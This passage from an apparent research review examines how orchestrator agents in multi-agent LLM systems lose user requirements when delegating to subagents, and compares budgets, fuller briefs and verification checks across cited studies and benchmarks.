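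Orchestrators that knew only the other models' names rarely delegated, averaging from 0.02 times per task on customer-service conversations to 0.41 on general research questions. This is a simpler explanation than poor briefs for why choosing a better subagent might not help much. The benchmark doesn't yet include runs in which orchestrators can't delegate, so it can't show whether they would have done better alone.

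### Unequal budgets

A system with several agents may do better than a single agent simply because it usually does more work. This is an obvious concern about Anthropic's internal comparison, since its multi-agent systems use many more tokens.

In *Lost in Delegation*, the limits on searches and pages also favoured delegation. For five books, the single agent could make 10 searches, while the orchestrator could start 10 subagents with two searches each, or 20 in total. The delegating systems could also open twice as many pages in total. They still did worse on average, so a lack of total budget can't explain their losses, though the larger budget could explain some of the gains, such as those of Qwen3-30B. The limit on each subagent, however, put delegation at a disadvantage, because a subagent with a difficult book couldn't use searches allotted to one with an easy book.

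Kim and colleagues say they matched their systems for computing budget, with the same number of reasoning tokens per trial. But single agents took an average of 7.2 turns, while centralized systems, which have an orchestrator, took 27.7 and hybrid systems took 44.3. They also report about three times as many successes per thousand tokens for single agents as for centralized systems. Since the two had nearly the same success rate, they can't have used the same number of tokens by that measure.

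There may be no single fair way to match budgets. If four agents share the tokens that one agent would have had, each has fewer for reasoning, and some of the total goes to messages between agents. Giving each agent the full allowance instead lets the system use four times as many tokens. Developers may also care more about money or waiting time than about tokens.

Tran and Kiela (2026), cited by Stojanovska and colleagues, report in their paper's title that single agents outperform multi-agent systems on "multi-hop reasoning under equal thinking token budgets". Multi-hop questions require a chain of facts in which one answer leads to the next. By Kim and colleagues' reasoning, such questions are poorly suited to delegation even when the budgets match.

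### What an accuracy gap combines

Even with identical budgets, a difference in accuracy would not be a measure of handoff loss. Suppose a single agent gets 75 answers out of 100 right and a delegating system gets 65. The difference could include:

- briefs that omitted or changed part of the request
- subagents that searched differently, or gave up sooner, than a single agent would have
- failures that the subagents didn't report
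- correct reports that the orchestrator ignored or merged badly

The ten-point difference is also a net figure. The delegating system could have lost 15 points because briefs were altered and gained five because its subagents worked in fresh, shorter contexts. For the same reason, a delegating system that ties with a single agent may still be losing requirements.

A comparison could isolate the effect of requirements lost in the brief by adding a third system with the same subagents and limits as the delegating system, plus re-grounding. Bu and colleagues did this for fixed pipelines, but *Lost in Delegation* does not. Its traces show that altered briefs caused some of the errors, but not how much of the gap between the delegating system and the single agent they account for.

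The tasks also leave out much of what users ask for. A question about a book's release year has one correct answer and hardly any conditions. No task in the four datasets limited agents to official sources, capped spending or ruled out any actions. An orchestrator could answer every question correctly without having to pass on such a requirement.

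## Tests of better briefs and of checks on the merged result

An orchestrator can last notice a lost requirement before the user sees the result when it merges the subagents' work. It usually still has the user's request in its context and could compare the merged result with it. Researchers have tested fuller briefs, which might prevent lost requirements, and checks on the subagents' work, which might catch them.

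### How merging hides a loss

An orchestrator that merges reports hasn't seen the work behind them. In the rental example, each short report satisfies its brief, so the reports pass a check against the briefs.

Merging can also remove the last clues. Even if the Lisbon report had named the letting agency, a table with columns only for rules and fines would have left the name out.

*Uno-Orchestra* (2026) describes a real run in which the orchestrator assigned no subtask to check the combined result. A user had lost track of some changes to a project and wanted them merged into the main version. One subagent found the changes, but they conflicted with the existing text of a biography page. The subagent resolved the conflict by rewriting the page, which changed the person's position from Stanford postdoc to PhD candidate at UW. The software accepted the merge, but the run failed because the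 content had changed.

A check of each original condition against the rental table would do better, but not equally well for all four:

| Condition | What the merged table shows | What the check can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Fines in euros | Lisbon's fines are in dollars | The condition is unmet, and the orchestrator can convert the fines |
| Rules in force on 1 March 2026 | No dates | Nobody has shown that the rules applied on that date |
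| Official sources only | No sources | Nobody has shown that the sources are official |
| Unconfirmed entries marked | No marks | Nothing, because the table would look the same if every entry were confirmed |

A careful checker would report that it couldn't confirm the last three conditions, but a careless one might pass them. Neither could repair the table without another search, because the subagents never returned the evidence. If each report had included a source and date for every figure, the checker could have settled most of these questions immediately.

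*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) provides some evidence that this matters. In its system, subagents send the orchestrator a summary of their progress, a proposed change of direction, and the tool results that support it. The researchers removed one part at a time on the agent benchmark GAIA2, averaging two runs for each version. Every removal lowered the success rate, and removing the supporting tool results lowered it most.

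### Briefs that explain the purpose

Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SearchSwarm*, tried to improve both briefs and reports. In their harness for web research, subagents see only their briefs and can't delegate further. The harness tells the orchestrator to treat each subagent as a collaborator who has just joined the investigation. Besides the subtask, the brief should explain:

- why the subtask matters to the larger question
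- what the orchestrator has already established
- what is still uncertain
- which leads it has tried or ruled out

Lan and colleagues found that subagents with only a simple instruction tended to search aimlessly or investigate facts that the orchestrator had already confirmed.

A brief's explanation of why the subtask matters is the part most likely to include a user's requirement. In a brief about Lisbon, the orchestrator might write that the user is comparing the rules in three cities as they stood on 1 March 2026. But it could also explain the purpose as "for a comparison of three cities", which leaves out the date. The harness has no instruction for the orchestrator to copy the user's conditions into each brief.

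The instructions require subagents to cite a source for every important conclusion in their reports. The orchestrator must verify any finding that would change the direction of the research. Before answering, it must also show with citations that the answer satisfies every constraint in the question, which amounts to a check against the original request.

In one run, the user asked which Australian motorway fitted seven clues. Three subagents investigated different groups of clues, and all returned the Coomera Connector in Queensland. The orchestrator noticed that the clue about the construction consortium didn't quite fit, and sent two more subagents to check the contractors and the funding before it answered.

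The clues in such a question help identify the answer, so an orchestrator that dropped them would have a harder search. The requirement "official sources only" doesn't help find a fine, so an orchestrator could drop it and still continue the search.

### Training a model to delegate

Lan and colleagues also used the harness to produce training data. Some runs used one model as both orchestrator and subagent, while others paired a stronger orchestrator with weaker subagents, whose unreliable reports forced it to check more carefully. The researchers kept only runs with a correct final answer and no faults such as invented citations. They then trained Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model with 30 billion parameters, to imitate those runs.

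This filter didn't check the briefs, so a run with a poor brief could still become training data if the orchestrator recovered and answered correctly.

| Benchmark | Original model | After training, with delegation |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 43.4 | 68.1 |
| BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | 46.7 | 73.3 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 70.9 | 82.5 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 75.0 | 80.8 |

The original model never delegated, even in the new harness, so better instructions alone were not enough to make it delegate. Some of the trained model's improvement was also unrelated to delegation. On 200 BrowseComp questions, it scored 52.0 with its delegation tool switched off, compared with 43.5 for the original.

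A separate test used DeepSeek V3.2 without this training, again on 200 BrowseComp questions. The model scored 47.7 without a delegation tool, 50.0 with the tool and a bare description of its parameters, and 57.7 with the full harness. The full harness changed the briefs, but it also encouraged delegation and required citations, and the model delegated much more often, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the briefs' content. The full harness's gain over the bare tool is also only about 15 questions.

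### Checking at each handoff or only at the end

An orchestrator could check every report as it arrives, or check the merged result once. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) compared early and late checks for a different problem, false figures in a fixed sequence of four agents. A researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned them into a report, and a reviewer checked the report for internal consistency. After the first stage, a program altered 346 figures across 140 questions.

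In the paper's illustration, a cost of $63.1 billion becomes $71.2 billion. The analyst calculates an 8.3% increase from the false figure, the writer attributes the increase to supply chains, and the reviewer approves the analysis, which is now internally consistent.

The same tool, which compared figures with reference values, produced very different results depending on where the researchers used it:

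| Where the tool checked | False figures that survived | Reports free of them | Quality score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 60.7% | 18.6% | 4.16 |
| Only at the end | 58.4% | 20.0% | 4.44 |
| At every handoff | 16.2% | 68.6% | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than its method. Their comparison probably exaggerates the effect of timing, because the checks at the handoffs sent corrections to the next agent, but no agent could correct an error that the final check flagged. A fairer test would have returned the report to the writer after the final check.

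In another of their experiments, a similar tool found 91.9% of the false figures right after the program inserted them and 67.1% in the final report. A late check followed by a revision might therefore have removed many of them.

The first handoff check caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three together caught 76.9%. The third caught only 10.7%, which Singh and Pawar take to mean that errors had become nearly impossible to recover. But only 24.6% of the errors were still present at that stage, so the third check couldn't have caught many more.

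In about a third of the cases the early checks caught, the next agent dropped the false figure but didn't insert the correct one, leaving a gap in the report. These gaps lowered the quality score, although the score measured only internal consistency, not accuracy.

These percentages don't apply to lost requirements. The tool could compare each false figure in a message with the correct one, but an orchestrator delegating a search doesn't have the correct figures. A checker also can't find an omitted condition in the message unless it has a list of what should be there.

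Here too, evidence is probably easier to check before another agent transforms it. Once an orchestrator converts Lisbon's fines into euros, the dollar signs that pointed to an American audience are gone. For a missing requirement, the earliest useful check would be on the brief, before the subagent starts. Singh and Pawar recommend checks wherever a system merges parallel results, but they tested only a single chain of agents.

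### Acceptance tests from an agent that has seen the task

Xu, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, compared two ways of checking subagents that never see the original task. In the simpler system, a model checks each result against the subtask's instruction, which is the kind of check that the rental reports passed.

In the researchers' own system, VeriMAP, a planner that has seen the whole task writes each subtask's instruction and acceptance tests. Some tests are short programs, and others are criteria that a model uses to judge the result. If a result fails, the subagent tries again, and after repeated failures the planner writes a new plan. Both systems used GPT-4.1 as the planner and GPT-4o mini for the subtasks.

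The difference was largest on BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of difficult programming tasks:

| Measure | Checked against the instruction | Checked with the planner's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 28.4% | 40.5% |
| Wrong results accepted | 71.6% | 23.0% |
| Correct results rejected | 0% | 21.6% |

The first two figures for the simpler check add up to 100%, so it apparently accepted every result, right or wrong. That would explain why letting the simpler system replan didn't improve its accuracy on these tasks. With VeriMAP, replanning raised accuracy from 31.1% to 40.5%.

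In one of the mathematics problems, a check failed because it covered too little. The task was to find a value of *x* that does not solve an equation, whatever the value of *a*. A subagent proposed 2 and −2, although −2 solves the equation for every *a*. The simpler checker was given only the context for that step and accepted both. VeriMAP's plan passed on information from the first step and included a test that rejected −2, and the subagent then corrected its answer.

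The planner's tests worked less well on MultiHopRAG, a set of questions about news articles, where nearly all the tests were written criteria. VeriMAP accepted slightly more wrong results there than the simpler check did (21.2% against 18.8%). With o3 as the planner, VeriMAP's accuracy on these questions was 10 points lower than the simpler system's, and with Claude Sonnet 4 it was 14 points lower. The requirement "official sources only" would probably need a written criterion too.

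Xu and colleagues report costs in dollars rather than tokens. VeriMAP generally cost more per task than a single agent, with a difference on the order of $0.001. The tests used cheap models and short tasks, so this difference is a poor guide to the cost of checking a long research job.

The comparison also changes more than the information the checker receives, because VeriMAP's planner has to name every input and output, and its checker applies several specific tests instead of one general instruction. The same planner also writes both the instructions and the tests, so if it omits the date from the Lisbon brief, it may well omit it from the tests too.

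### Giving the checker the original request

A checker that receives the user's own words doesn't depend on the planner's memory in this way. *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) describes a verifier that receives the original task, the proposed answer and the supporting reports. The verifier first marks each requirement as answered or missing, then checks the facts, exact values, scope and format. The system also gives the original constraints to the subagents that do the research, so a constraint can reach them even if the brief omits it.

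*Dittany* (2026) instead turns the request into a "task contract". Its mandatory requirements determine when the task is complete, while the user's preferences help choose between suitable plans. This separation would keep "official sources only" from becoming a preference, if the contract records it as mandatory. At each handoff, *Maat* (2026) compares messages with a stored reference and a list of required fields, using fixed rules instead of a model. Such rules give consistent results if the reference contains the right requirements.

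*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) includes prompts for two ways of checking the merged result. In one, the orchestrator stops delegating after it has combined the work and tests the result against the requirements itself. In the other, it assigns the testing to subagents and must state the relevant requirements in each assignment. A requirement that it left out of the original briefs could be missing from these assignments too.

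Soldani points out that even a fresh subagent is not a fully independent checker. In Claude Code, it normally reads the same project instructions as the main agent and by default runs on the same model, so it may make the same mistakes. It also needs a copy of the request, which a fork would already have.

*TeamBench* (2026) gives a planner and a verifier the full specification, while the agent doing the work sees only a short summary and the planner's messages. The verifier must check every requirement and may pass the work only if all are satisfied. With this setup, researchers could directly test how much the full specification helps the verifier by running it twice on the same results, once with the full specification and once with only the summary. Neither VeriMAP's comparison nor Singh and Pawar's isolates that effect.

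### The cost of sending more context

Sending a subagent everything the orchestrator has would also deliver the request, but it can make the subagent's work worse. Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AOrchestra*, tested this on 50 GAIA tasks. They kept the subagents' model, tools and standing instructions the same, and changed only the context that accompanied each instruction:

| Context sent with the instruction | Reported average | Correct answers implied by the detailed scores |
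|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 42 of 50 |
| Everything the orchestrator had | 84% | 42 of 50 |
| A selection made by the orchestrator | 96% | 46 of 50 |

The reported averages don't all match the paper's scores for GAIA's three difficulty levels, which average out to 84%, 84% and 92%. The selection did best either way, but on the detailed scores it leads by only four tasks. Ruan and colleagues attribute the weaker result with full context to irrelevant material. They don't report token use for this comparison.

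This comes close to testing whether subagents benefit from seeing the request, but full context also includes the rest of the orchestrator's history. A test of re-grounding would give subagents only the brief and the request. GAIA scores the final answer, so the results wouldn't show whether a subagent had followed a condition such as "official sources only".

Some inherited material can mislead a subagent. *The Delegation Danger Band* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested subagents that inherit a conclusion the parent agent has since corrected. In one example, a subagent has to find the largest spending category from grocery purchases of $40 and $30 and dining purchases of $50, $25 and $40. A note written before the later dining purchases names groceries, and a newer note names dining. The subagent can always work out the answer from the purchases.

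Four small Qwen3 models averaged 71.5% accuracy with only the evidence and 94.8% when the researchers added the correct conclusion. When the researchers also added 32 copies of the outdated conclusion, the average fell to 73.7%. With those copies, the model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 19 points lower than with the evidence alone, but those with 4 and 8 billion still scored 15 and 13 points higher. Using 32 copies is extreme, and the 94.8% is an upper bound because the researchers chose exactly the right conclusion to pass on.

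The larger models did well only because they could compare the two notes. When the researchers removed the correct note, the 8-billion-parameter model chose the outdated conclusion 94% of the time.

A user's corrections could cause similar trouble. A user might first ask for today's rules, then change the request to the rules on 1 March 2026. A capable subagent with the full conversation would probably follow the later instruction, but one whose brief contains only the first has the wrong date and nothing to compare it with. Copying the original request is therefore safe only if the copy includes later changes.

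Length is a more predictable drawback. Copying a 100,000-token conversation to three subagents gives them 300,000 tokens to process before any of them starts work, although a harness can sometimes reuse text it has already processed. The rental request would take perhaps a hundred tokens, so three copies would add almost nothing.

A subagent that sees the whole request may also do more than its part. The Lisbon subagent might research Prague too, or convert its fines at an exchange rate that the other subagents don't use. Xu and colleagues hide the original task from subagents to limit their scope, and Lan and colleagues tell the orchestrator to give enough background without letting subagents drift from their assignments. Neither paper measures how often subagents exceed their part. A brief could include the user's full request, labeled as reference, and then state that this subagent should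 cover only Lisbon and leave the conversion to the orchestrator.
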